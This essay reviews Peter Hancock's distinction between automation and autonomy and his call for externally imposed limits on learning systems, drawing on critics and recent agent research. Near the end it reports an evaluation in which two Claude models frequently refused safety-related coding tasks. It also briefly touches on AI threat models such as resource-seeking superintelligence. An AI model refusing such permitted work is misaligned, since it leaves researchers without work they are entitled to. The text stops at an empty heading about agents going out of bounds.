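# Peter Hancock on automation, autonomy and the case for imposed limits

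## What does Hancock mean by automation and autonomy?

Peter A. Hancock argues that machines that learn from use and work with less and less human contact differ from ordinary automation and need limits imposed by people. He wants people to set those limits now, through design, programming and rules, before the machines develop much further. He makes this case mainly in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), an article in the journal *Ergonomics*. Hancock is a research professor of psychology at the University of Central Florida, with a doctorate in human performance from the University of Illinois and a higher doctorate in human-machine systems from Loughborough University in England, according to his university page, *Peter Adrian Hancock*.

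Hancock works in human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and the design of systems to suit them. His thinking about autonomy starts from a problem that people in the field have known about for decades.

### The person left watching

When a machine takes over a task, someone usually still has to watch it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement works badly in her paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, yet they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the system and rescuing it in an emergency. Operators who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill, so they are out of practice when a situation arises that the machine cannot handle. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives them fewer chances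 to practise.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. Over a long watch they miss more signals and react more slowly to the ones they catch, a decline that researchers call the vigilance decrement. Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, applies this to partly automated cars, whose drivers become passive monitors. Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University was blunter in his statement for a 2016 conference panel that included Hancock, printed in Brill, Bliss and colleagues' *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*. He calls an operator who must watch a system for hundreds of hours and then step in within seconds "doomed to fail". Christopher Brill, who organised the panel, added that the motion of a car can by itself make a passive passenger drowsy. Alarms only partly solve the problem, because drivers who have lost track of what the system is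 doing may hear the alarm and still not understand what they need to do, as the World Road Association (PIARC) describes in *Automation and Human Factors*.

Hancock thinks people are good at driving but bad at monitoring a car that drives itself, so he does not attribute any of this to general human clumsiness. He calls driving the most practised skill in the world. He reckons human drivers would prove well above 99.9999% reliable if somebody counted every time vehicles could have collided and did not. Nobody has made that count, so the figure is his guess.

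Researchers use scales called levels of automation to rank systems by how much of a task the machine does. Thomas Sheridan, whose work Hancock thinks influenced much of the later thinking, proposed a scale with ten levels. In the version that *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reproduces, the computer gives no help at the lowest level, and at the highest it selects the task, carries it out and decides whether to tell the human.

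The best-known scale today is for driving and comes from SAE International, an engineers' society that sets vehicle standards. Level 0 means no automation. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may alert the driver to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver within set conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) labels level 2 "hands off", level 3 "eyes off", level 4 "mind off" and level 5 "steering wheel optional". The monitoring problem is worst at levels 2 and 3, where the person does little but may suddenly have to take full control. Hancock thinks a ship's crew might have time to recover control, but a driver in fast or dense traffic probably will not.

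Hancock has other objections to the scale. Level 0 is not a true zero, because cars had cruise control, a form of automation, long before anyone drew up the levels. The levels are numbered as if they were evenly spaced, but the real jumps between them are unequal. A scale from 0 to 5 also encourages people to treat 5 as the goal. He argues that engineers came to use a description as a plan, without asking hard enough whether anyone needed to reach level 5.

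### From what to automate to what to constrain

Hancock (2014) had raised that question in *Automation: How Much Is Too Much?*, six years before the driving essay. He complained that people keep asking whether they can automate a task and too rarely ask whether they should. He suggested that automating every technical function without limit would eventually ruin the quality of human life, and he discussed tasks and pastimes that people might exempt from automation altogether. His answer to the title's question is "it depends", followed by a question mark. The outcome therefore depends on each designer's decisions about what to automate and when, which he calls "critical and fateful".

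Hancock later used driving as his example of what people stand to lose through automation. In the 2020 essay he expects it to become a hobby for enthusiasts, much as steam trains have. He asks what will become of the satisfaction of controlling one's own course on an open road, and he notes that people also give up some privacy and freedom of movement when they stop driving. Even if automated cars were very safe, these objections would remain.

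In the 2014 paper, people still decide which tasks to hand over to machines, and the worry is that they will hand over too many. In the 2017 article, Hancock is concerned with "a cadre of ever-more independent, autonomous systems" emerging amid the general growth of automation. Their contact with any human controller is becoming thinner and more remote, "perhaps necessarily so". He therefore asks for constraints on the systems themselves that favour human beings, rather than limits on which tasks machines are given. He admits in the article's abstract that he is "not sanguine" about how society will respond.

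Hancock published "Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles" in *Ergonomics* in 2019, followed by a reply to commentators. The driving essay came out in 2020. "Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions", by far the longest of these pieces at 26 pages, appeared online in 2021 and in a 2022 issue of the journal *Human–Computer Interaction*, with commentaries by other researchers and another reply from Hancock.

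### The two definitions

Hancock defined both terms in "Designing Limits to Autonomous Systems", his statement for the 2016 panel. Brill and colleagues print the statement in full. He credited the definitions to the manuscript of his 2017 article, which he was still preparing. He defined automation as systems that run through "largely deterministic steps", usually repeatedly, and end in one of a "limited set of pre-defined outcomes" that their designers had in mind. Autonomous systems, by contrast, "are generative and learn, evolve and permanently change their functional capacities" in response to information about their operation and surroundings, and their actions "necessarily become more indeterminate across time".

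Cruise control fits the first definition. The driver sets a speed. The controller repeatedly compares that speed with the actual one, giving the engine more power if the car is slow and less if it is fast. The steps are deterministic in the sense that the same readings produce the same response, even ten years later. The outcomes are also closed. Either the car holds its speed or the driver brakes and the device switches off, and the designers anticipated both results. Hancock's definition of autonomous systems has no matching phrase about outcomes, but the word "generative" seems to mean that such a system can produce behaviour that nobody listed beforehand.

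Now suppose a car keeps learning on the road. Each time it merges into traffic, it records how the other drivers responded and adjusts its rule for how large a gap it needs. After a winter in Boston, it merges differently from an identical car that spent the winter in rural Kansas, and the difference stays.

The word "permanently" makes the definition of autonomy hard to meet. Adaptive cruise control slows down behind a lorry and speeds up again when the lorry turns off. These adjustments don't change what it can do afterwards, so it remains automation. If a carmaker trained a car's software on millions of miles of driving but froze the software before sale, the car would also fall short of the definition, however well it drove. It would qualify once it began to learn from its own trips.

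Hancock says that learning "necessarily" makes a system more indeterminate, which is a strong claim. He is surely right that the longer the two cars drive, the less an engineer can predict about them from the original design alone. But someone who rides in one of them every day may find it more predictable over time, just as a thermostat that learns a household's hours becomes more regular with use. Later in the statement, Hancock gives a different reason for concern: the actions of these systems grow more opaque as their computing capacity increases. He somewhat conflates this opacity with indeterminacy, although a fixed program can be opaque because it is too large for anyone to follow.

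Hancock's distinction between automation and autonomy does not depend on how much of the job the machine does, which is what the levels of automation measure. A modern lift works without an operator and would sit near the top of Sheridan's scale, but it is still automation in Hancock's sense because it follows fixed steps to reach a short list of floors. Software that only recommends a route to a human driver sits near the bottom of the scale. It would still count as autonomous if it kept permanently changing what it could do in response to the trips it observed.

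### Two stages of one development

Hancock describes automation and autonomy as "differing serial stages of computational evolution". He introduces autonomous systems as standing "in apparent contrast" to automation, but emphasises the word "apparent" because he does not see the two as opposites. In his view, autonomy grows out of increasing levels of automation and could not arise without them. He expects that some automation will become autonomous quickly and some never will, because simple automation does the job well enough and nobody has much reason to make it more complex.

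Hancock means his evolutionary language fairly literally. He likens the development of technology to the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits acquired during their lives. The comparison suits machines rather well, since a manufacturer can copy what one car has learned into every car of the next model. Hancock also says that Lamarck and Darwin differ fundamentally only over the passage of time. Few biologists would accept this, because natural selection does not require acquired traits to pass to offspring. The error does little damage to his main point about speed. He expects these systems to evolve many orders of magnitude faster than human beings.

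Other writers relate the two terms differently. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, treats autonomy as a subset of automation with an emphasis on active decision making. The history in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is closer to Hancock's view. It runs from mechanical devices such as George Westinghouse's pneumatic air brake, through the "adaptive automation" of the 1980s, to the learning systems of this century. But that history only gives the order in which the technologies appeared, while Hancock makes the stronger claim that the later stage develops out of the earlier one.

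If Hancock is right, nobody can permanently sort machines into those that need limits and those that don't. A device may leave the factory as plain automation and become autonomous after an upgrade that lets it learn. This complicates any rule based on the word "autonomous", and it helps explain why he wants the constraints in place early.

The claim is slightly at odds with the 2020 essay, where Hancock insists that progress through the stages of driving automation is "neither necessary nor obligatory" and expects the change from manual to fully automated driving to come more in jumps than gradually. The two texts are consistent if Hancock was describing where development is heading in the 2016 statement and denying in the essay that people have to follow it there.

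### Learning, with or without goals

Hancock's 2016 definition of autonomy doesn't mention goals, which are central to many discussions of AI. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, finds the most vivid form of the fear of autonomous AI in an artificial superintelligence with "self-generated goals and interests" that diverge from those of humankind. Hancock's test is easier to pass, because a system meets it by learning, changing permanently and becoming harder to predict, even if its only goals are the ones its makers gave it.

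Hancock uses the word "goals" elsewhere in his statement, in a passage about people. He writes that their habit of looking after themselves and their own small group often brings them into conflict with the "goals and aspirations of the putative 'other'". The others he lists are distant kin, other living things and the environment. He does not include machines, though a reader could easily add them.

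In the abstract of *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems*, Hancock calls autonomous systems "nascent forms of independent entity". There he describes their independence from human controllers, who have less and less contact with them, but he does not mention machines having aims of their own.

In the driving essay, Hancock comes closest to the idea of autonomy when he discusses animals. Oxen, he writes, showed "relatively little independent intentionality", while sled dogs were clever enough for their drivers to control them less closely. Given rigid constraints, some animals can work "almost independently (autonomously)" of a human supervisor. His example is the donkey wheel at Carisbrooke Castle in England, where donkeys walk inside a wheel to raise a bucket from a very deep well and, once trained, need little further attention. "Autonomously" here means without supervision. By the 2016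 definitions, the trained donkey looks much more like automation, because it repeats the same steps to produce a single outcome.

Kieslich (2021) summarises the 2022 paper in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, one of the published commentaries on it. According to Kieslich, Hancock traces a development towards a point, perhaps soon, at which machines become "truly independent agents". The phrase is Kieslich's, and it is unclear whether it means only that machines would act without supervision or also that they would choose their own goals.

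Hancock's definition of autonomy would also cover a machine that keeps the same assigned goal for its whole working life and finds unforeseen ways of reaching it. The idea that his autonomous systems form or revise their own goals is therefore an interpretation of his argument. Readers might infer it because he warns of existential threats, and because a system that permanently changes what it can do might also come to change what it is trying to do.

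## Does the distinction hold up?

The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without using any AI. A sailor switches the gun on, and it searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches a preset profile of speed and angle of approach. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), Schraagen uses these guns to show that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition. They are autonomous under the US Defense Department's definition because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human intervention. They don't meet the definition Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022, which Schraagen takes to require learning.

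Hancock would have to side with Taddeo and Blanchard, because the guns fit his definition of automation. But the guns are just as deadly whichever word people use, so his distinction may not identify an important difference.

### Other places to draw the line

Engineers commonly call a machine autonomous if it can reach a given goal without further human input. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015) also require that the machine stay within rules or laws, and that nobody could have written explicit instructions for every situation it will meet. They class an aircraft's autopilot as automation and a driverless car as autonomous. Another of their examples is a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences. If its software never changes after leaving the factory, the tractor is autonomous by their test but not by Hancock's.

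Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), distinguish two properties that people confuse. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were fairly self-sufficient but had little self-directedness. They could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Hancock's definition takes no account of permission, so he would count a rover that learned from every drive as autonomous even if engineers approved each move.

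Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (2002), define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from more basic motivations. Greed, for example, may produce the goal of robbing a bank. They argue that, in theory, an agent either can generate goals or cannot, so autonomy has no degrees. They also allow motivations to be innate, which makes their test much easier to pass. Suppose a robot has a built-in "hunger" that rises as its battery runs down, until it forms the goal of finding a charger. It would pass even if it never learned anything, and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock comes close to passing too. Wheeler's test for full autonomy is much stricter, since it requires a machine to arrive at its own life-plan and revise that plan in the light of experience.

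Bradshaw and colleagues treat goal generation as a kind of self-sufficiency. This looks like a misreading, because Luck and his co-authors say an agent can depend on others to achieve its goals and still be autonomous.

Hancock's test differs from all of these when applied to a spam filter that retrains itself on whatever its owner deletes. The filter permanently changes what it can do, so he would have to count it as autonomous. But its owner supplies both its goal and the corrections it learns from, and it can only sort mail.

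These definitions serve different purposes, so no single one is correct. Someone who worries about a machine turning against people cares most about where its goals come from. An engineer who wants to replace an operator asks whether the machine can do the job alone. Hancock's criterion is most useful for asking how long people's existing knowledge of a machine will stay reliable.

### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

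Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, raise a more basic objection. They write that machines are "deterministic, algorithmic entities", so the distinction between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder". They describe a pilot who treats the autopilot as one of the plane's controls and sets a heading as one might choose a floor in a lift. The same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission in which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. However, the pilot can easily check what the autopilot does, but must believe the drone will help when it matters.

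There is some evidence that perceived autonomy depends on the observer. Bryson's 2026 slides, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, describe a pilot study of a humanoid robot. People who saw more of how the robot worked understood it better, and perceived it as less autonomous and more under human control. The results are preliminary, but it is plausible that a machine seems less independent once people can see why it does things.

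The best reply is that a machine can change whether or not anyone is watching. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose account Wheeler discusses, argues that learning gives machines a kind of individuality, because two that start out identical can end up responding differently to the same situation. This is true of the two cars that spent a winter in different places. It is also compatible with determinism, because an engineer with a record of everything a car had sensed could in principle replay its history and reproduce its behaviour. So Hancock's "more indeterminate" can only mean that the behaviour is harder to foresee, not that it has no cause.

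Lyons and colleagues partly concede this. They call the difference between the autopilot and the wingman "qualitative and real", and they list learning, adaptability and self-governance as important features of autonomy. At least the first two are facts about the machine. Their objection is stronger against Hancock's remarks about opacity, because how opaque a system is depends on who is examining it and with what tools.

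### Goals that someone else sets

Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives would stop using the word "autonomous" for machines. *Hasta la vista baby*, a summary of their 2023 paper by their research group, the TAS Functionality Node, uses the T-800 from the *Terminator* films as its main example. The T-800 adapts, and its abilities and decisions evolve, but they deny that it is autonomous because another agent sets its overall goals and limits, which takes away its freedom of choice. They also worry that calling a machine autonomous suggests it is a moral agent that can be blamed, although nobody can fine or jail a computer for a bad decision. They want responsibility to stay with the people who design, develop and operate the machine.

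Other researchers share their view of present machines. Hossaini writes in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that living organisms draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current systems pursue only the ends others assign them. Bryson describes an AI companion as a large trained model with added guardrails and a memory for each user, and calls it "by no means autonomous".

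If autonomy requires self-set goals, there may be no autonomous systems today, and a call to limit them would apply to nothing. Hancock's definition avoids this problem. It describes the T-800 almost word for word, and most people would want limits on a T-800 no matter who had chosen its mission. The objection by Smith and her co-authors also creates a problem for anyone who wants to constrain such machines. If limits set by others remove autonomy, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as people limited it, however much it kept learning.

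Soldiers also take their goals and limits from others. Smith and her co-authors could answer that a soldier can refuse an order, which seems right about autonomy in people. But that answer mainly shows that "autonomy" is a loaded word for Hancock to use. He could speak of "systems that keep learning in use" instead and lose very little. The change would probably help, because his phrase "independent entity" makes it easier to blame the machine for what its makers did.

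### Autonomy within bounds

Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous system" a misnomer for a different reason. No machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a thermostat seems autonomous if its task is narrow enough, but a household one would be useless outdoors in an Antarctic winter.

Schraagen develops this into the idea of bounded autonomy. He borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason about a simplified model of the world because the world is too complex for them. Schraagen thinks machines act autonomously only with regard to such simplified models. He starts from David Kaber's framework, in which an autonomous agent must be able to keep working in its environment, need no help from others, and be free to define its own goals and strategy. For Kaber, an agent that lacks this last freedom is merely automated. Schraagen prefers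 to call its autonomy bounded, because it depends on parameters and goals that people set beforehand. In a military operation, hundreds of people may help decide what a weapon should do and within what constraints.

Hancock can accept most of this. He writes in his 2020 essay that no autonomous vehicle "will actually be completely autonomous", because it will belong to a transport system that needs information on where every vehicle is going. His definition requires learning and lasting change, which a machine can have within limits.

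The disagreement is about whether the bounds will last. Schraagen thinks people can keep control by setting a system's parameters in advance, except when the system learns without outside intervention. He calls such systems "essentially unpredictable" and expects responsible military commanders to reject them. This exception is very close to Hancock's distinction, but Hancock has little confidence in that sort of restraint.

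Some of Schraagen's wider scepticism is out of date. He repeats Kaber's 2018 judgement that no system is autonomous outside known and static environments. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, which is neither fully known nor static.

### Do the stages share the faults of the levels?

Hancock also argues that the boundaries between the SAE driving levels blur, so that some elements of level 2 link directly to level 4. With six levels, the scale has no middle one. It also assumes that control is zero-sum, so that whatever the machine gains the human must lose. He considers this assumption perhaps more insidious because nobody states it. He sees no reason why both could not gain, if people thought of machines more as team-mates than as replacements. An anti-lock system, for example, pulses the brakes faster than any driver could, so the driver can still steer while braking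 hard.

His own view of automation and autonomy as "serial stages" avoids some of these problems. The stages aren't numbered, so nobody will mistake them for equal steps. But in the 2016 statement that Brill and colleagues print, he wrote that decreasing interaction with machines brings "decreasing system control on behalf of any human agency", which is the zero-sum assumption he criticised four years later. He also wrote there of systems moving to a "higher level of complexity and/or autonomy", which makes autonomy sound like the top of a scale.

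Readers may use the stages as a plan, even though Hancock was not recommending this direction. Bradshaw and colleagues quote a US Defense Science Board report which found that people had repeatedly tried and failed to turn ideas about autonomy from the 1970s into development roadmaps. Bächle (2023) writes in *The age of machine autonomy* that engineers already understand autonomy as the next step after automation.

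The order of the stages is a bigger problem. Hancock expects machines with fixed behaviour to develop into machines that learn, but most of today's AI models learn first, during training, and what they learned then stays fixed while they run.

### A thermostat, a taxi and an AI agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns through training, which adjusts a vast set of numbers called weights. Most AI agents use such a model to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that continually updating the weights is costly and complex, so most developers deploy agents with models whose weights stay fixed. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (October 2026) also describes deployed agents as largely static.

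A frozen model can still be part of a system that changes. The agent in *Memento-Skills* keeps a library of skills outside the model. For each task, it retrieves a relevant skill, carries it out and revises the library based on the result. *Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much agents gain from a similar external memory when they receive verdicts on their work and corrections afterwards. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a comparison system that could look things up in a fixed store. The feedback also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks, without any change to the model's weights.

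Under Hancock's definition, a lasting change can be in the weights or in a memory. An agent that keeps a lasting memory meets that part of the definition, but would not with its memory switched off. His word "permanently" is a little strong, since people can usually delete a memory or restore an earlier copy. Agents' weights may also soon change after deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares changes to an agent's context with changes to its weights after deployment, and recommends studying how to make the two work together.

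The table applies Hancock's criteria, and the question of goals, to an ordinary thermostat, a driverless taxi whose software changes only when the company updates it, and an AI agent with a lasting memory.

| | Thermostat | Driverless taxi | AI agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps? | Yes | No: the software is fixed between updates, but nobody listed the steps | No: it chooses its steps as it goes |
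| Permanent change during use? | No | Not through its own trips | Yes, in its memory, though usually not in its weights |
| Growing unpredictability? | No | Not between updates | Possibly |
| Self-set goals? | No | No: the passenger chooses the destination | Only subgoals: a person sets the main task |

The thermostat is plainly automation. The taxi fits neither of Hancock's definitions well. It doesn't learn from its own trips, so it is not autonomous in his sense, but it also doesn't follow a specific set of steps that someone wrote down. Many of the most capable machines now in use also fit neither category well.

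Machines in that gap can still surprise people, and Wheeler describes two cases that did not depend on a machine learning after its release. In the first, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of cars too slightly for the eye to notice, and a network that had learned to recognise cars classified the altered pictures as something else. In the second, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, the software identified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

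The agent is the best match for Hancock's idea of autonomy. *Decoupling Memory from Context* shows that if an agent adds each lesson to its memory, the text it must read for every new task grows in proportion to the number of past tasks, but if it retrieves only a limited amount, the length stays constant. In both designs, what the agent reads comes to depend on experience that its developers never saw, so they may find it harder to predict how it will approach a task, even if its user finds it more reliable.

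Schraagen judges that AI can formulate subgoals but not the top-level goal, which fits the agent in the table. But subgoals can matter a great deal. For example, when a person asks an agent to make a website faster, the agent, not the person, chooses which files to delete along the way.

Hancock's distinction holds up best where it separates machines that keep changing in use from machines that don't. Hager and colleagues point out that engineers can usually test automation against all the inputs it will meet, or at least a representative set, and so guarantee what it will do. If a machine keeps learning, a test shows only how it behaved at the time. That is a good reason to want limits that still hold after release, and it doesn't depend on the word "autonomous", on machines setting their own goals or on a sequence of stages. But the distinction is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine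 is. The naval guns never learn, yet Schraagen notes that they will destroy a friendly target if it matches their profile.

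## Why does Hancock say that limits must be imposed from outside?

Hancock's argument for imposed limits can be set out in five steps, all from his 2016 panel statement, which Brill and colleagues print.

1. Automation is growing into autonomy.
2. Autonomous systems learn, so their actions become less predictable and more opaque over time.
3. These systems have less and less contact with human operators, and people lose control as the contact shrinks.
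4. The systems change many orders of magnitude faster than human beings do.
5. People should therefore design, program, promulgate and impose human-centred constraints on them, and should do it now.

The abstract of *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* repeats the claim that contact is shrinking and the call for constraints, but the word "now" comes from the 2016 statement.

The argument doesn't depend on its first step, because the other steps would still apply to learning machines that came straight from a laboratory without passing through a stage of plain automation. The later steps need more support.

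### From unpredictable to dangerous

A machine can be unpredictable and harmless. Even the people who wrote a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, but it can only move pieces on a board. To argue from unpredictability to a need for limits, Hancock also needs a premise about the machine's goals or how much damage it can cause.

He could add a premise about goals. The fear that Wheeler describes includes a superintelligence whose intentions leave out human well-being, so the machine would not have to be malicious. It might not have to invent its own goals either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and remove threats to that goal, and people could be both resources and threats. Others think the whole picture is mistaken. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, calls the idea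 of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth".

Hancock's 2016 statement doesn't contain a premise about goals. By "existential threats" he means the products of technological progress in general, in a passage that also covers war and the environment. He came closer to one in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2019), written with Paul Salmon and Anthony Carden. That article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They raise the possibility of several AGI systems fighting one another, none of which has human concerns as its main purpose.

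Hancock could also make his case without appealing to goals. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control to an AI agent. An assistant that only drafts emails can do little harm if its user reads them before sending, but a simple error by one that sends emails and spends money can do a lot. This argument is probably the better basis for Hancock's case, since the loss of control is already his third step. But it supports limits on how much people hand over to machines, which was his question in 2014, at least as well as it supports limits on the machines themselves.

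People can also reduce opacity directly. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants complied with a drone route-planning program twice as often when they saw the reasons for a proposed route change. That is encouraging, though a persuasive explanation might also lead people to accept a bad route.

The third step needs a qualification too, because less contact does not always mean less control. Someone who loads a dishwasher, chooses a programme and leaves the house has no contact with the machine for two hours, but still gets the result they chose because they exercised their control before leaving.

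### The donkey in the wheel

The donkeys that walk inside a wheel at Carisbrooke Castle are another example of control with hardly any contact. Hancock mentions them in his history of driving and doesn't connect them with his argument for limits, but they fit it well. Somebody has to lead a donkey that is loose in a field, because it goes where it likes, but a donkey inside the wheel can't wander off. Hancock's condition is that people frame the constraints "with sufficient ingenuity".

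The people who built the wheel didn't have to predict the donkey's every step or make it care about water. I think this is the best reason for imposing limits from outside, because a good constraint works whatever the animal wants. The wheel also makes the donkey more useful, so a limit doesn't have to be a drawback.

The comparison fails because a donkey can't learn the way an autonomous system can. Turning the wheel won't make it ten times stronger, and it will never work out how to take the wheel apart.

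### Limits that a machine can outgrow

Hancock's second step therefore creates a problem for his fifth. If a machine permanently changes its own abilities, the engineers who set its limits at the design stage are setting them for abilities they have never seen. The historian Michael Bess goes further in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, arguing that people should put off creating machines that can evolve on their own. He thinks the results might often be wonderful, but that such machines would be "fundamentally unpredictable" and people could neither know nor control what they turned themselves into.

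Hancock partly anticipated the problem. In 2016 he asked for boundaries "as these technologies evolve", which suggests people would keep revising them. But if machines change as fast as he says, the revisions may always come too late.

The fourth step is weaker than it sounds, however. Hancock compares the evolution of machines with human evolution, but people regulate machines by writing software, which can take days, and passing laws, which can take years. They also have some control over how fast machines change, because a company decides when to release its next model and whether that model may learn in use. Rapid change could be a reason to limit the rate of change, for example by requiring a new test after every major update.

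Some limits also depend less than others on what a machine can do. Suppose a delivery robot has a rule in its software against entering school playgrounds. The rule works only while the robot can recognise a playground, and further learning might impair that ability. A battery that lasts an hour limits how far the robot can travel on its own, whatever it learns.

### Who imposes the limits, and on whom?

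Hancock's four verbs (design, program, promulgate and impose) cover everything from a mechanical stop to a law. Neither the 2016 statement nor the 2017 abstract names a specific limit, such as a maximum speed or a forbidden task, or identifies a body to enforce one. Saying that the limits should favour human beings also does little to specify them, because people's interests conflict.

In opening remarks to the 2016 panel, Brill described a team that had driven a Tesla 2,994 miles from Los Angeles to New York in less than 59 hours, with the automation engaged 96% of the time and at speeds of up to nearly 90 miles an hour. The journalist who reported the trip asked whether drivers should be able to switch on Autopilot at such speeds. A cap would limit the machine in order to restrain the driver.

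Google's experimental car had the opposite problem. By leaving out the steering wheel and pedals, Google limited the person inside, who could not take over, and gave the machine more control. Yet in a 14-month trial of versions with controls, Google's engineers had to take over 341 times, and a fifth of those cases involved poor decisions by the automation.

A limit can also bind whoever makes or deploys the machine. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) calls for an "answerability chain" that traces whatever an AI agent does back to the person who authorised it. Such a chain would give that person a strong reason to restrict the agent. Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology, who sat on the panel with Hancock, doubted that blame can always fall on an individual. Some accidents come from combinations of events that neither the manufacturer nor the user could have anticipated. He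 thought society as a whole might have to answer for those, since it chose to accept the technology.

If Manzey is right, individual blame works worst in the situation that most worries Hancock, when a system does something that surprises everyone. Strict liability law partly addresses this, because it can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes even if the manufacturer was not careless.

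### A call that Hancock expects people to ignore

Hancock doesn't think people will set these limits. In 2016 he treats it as a fact that the constraints "will not be" enacted, and blames the "vacuity of the human species". In the 2017 abstract he is milder and insists that somebody must voice the warning anyway. Taken literally, the 2016 prediction would make his call pointless, so it is probably better read as a provocation to his colleagues. He ends the statement by admitting that he wavers between optimism he considers delusional and pessimism he considers rational.

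Hancock's pessimism about people creates a problem for his proposal. He thinks much of technology grew out of human conflict and people tend to look after their own small group. But the same people would set the limits, and they might well do so in their own favour. An army could keep a weapon under tight human control and still use it to massacre civilians.

The 2017 article makes this work the responsibility of human factors practitioners. According to its summary, they should put "user-centred concerns" above the technical and financial motives that drive the technology. On the panel, Brill wrote that his profession should "constrain or oppose" a system when necessary. Manzey argued that specialists who help build a harmful system, such as the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb, share the accountability for its use, even if society accepts the technology.

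This duty is hard for practitioners to carry out alone, because many of them work for the companies whose finances they are supposed to put second. They would need some backing, such as the authority to delay a release. The technology can also put people other than its users at risk. A driver in a hurry may want a car that forces its way into small gaps, but the drivers around it will not want it to do that.

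### The 2022 paper and its critics

Hancock returned to the subject at greater length in "Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions". According to Kieslich, he sees both great promise and existential threats in autonomous agents, and suggests measures for humanity to take.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, reports that Hancock mocks the phrase "real time" because it assumes a human timescale. An AI system might think through and carry out a complex plan before anyone noticed anything. Hancock also suggests that the change from present AI to self-aware agents could take "a single perceptual moment".

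In 2016 Hancock was concerned with how fast machines evolve, but how fast they act is a stronger reason to set limits in advance. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current before anyone could reach the switch, but only because an electrician installed it earlier. The idea that machines might suddenly become self-aware is far more speculative.

Carroll doubts that any of this would end in catastrophe. He expects a greater variety of AI systems and points out that people are very skilled at building common ground and trust with others. That may be too hopeful, because a machine could exploit people's readiness to trust.

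Nine commentaries follow the paper in the May 2022 issue, according to dblp's contents list for *Human-Computer Interaction, Volume 37*. Carroll wrote one of them, *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?* (2022), which cites his earlier work on designing with scenarios. Salmon, who applies human factors methods to the risks of AGI, titled his "Controlling the demon", and its subtitle refers to an "urgent need for controls". Selmer Bringsjord objects in his title that without "logic-based precision", what Hancock wants is "just wishful thinking". That is a fair complaint about the 2016 statement, which gives a programmer nothing to implement. Hancock closed the exchange with an 18-page reply, "Advisory adumbrations about autonomy's acceptability".

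Ben Shneiderman's book, which HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* introduces, favours devices that greatly amplify human abilities while people stay in control. If designers built only such devices, people would remain closely involved, and Hancock's third step would fail. But many customers want AI agents so that they can stop paying attention to a task.

Kieslich considers the growth of AI unstoppable and concentrates on public opinion, which he thinks may produce exaggerated hopes or fears. This complicates Hancock's prediction that society will do nothing, because a frightened public might demand limits quickly, though those limits could easily be the wrong ones.

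Richard Harper of Lancaster University attacks the argument most directly, in *The Intentions of Washing Machines*. He takes Hancock's most important claim to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. He knows of no human factors research that supports this, and says that Hancock cites none. He imagines a self-aware washing machine, which would be conscious of its intentions and able to disavow them. It could therefore refuse to do the laundry, perhaps because it would rather be a search engine. Harper finds this absurd and thinks real AI systems work well because they stick to particular tasks.

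Harper is right that learning to do a task better is no reason to expect self-awareness. But his claim about particular tasks is outdated. In 2023, Carroll listed sonnets, computer programs, news articles and philosophy essays among the things a single model, GPT-3, could write.

Some models also refuse work now. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found that two Claude models frequently refused to engage with safety-related tasks. This suggests that refusal is a poor sign of self-awareness, since developers train models to turn down some requests. A machine can also cause trouble without being self-aware.

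### Agents that went out of bounds

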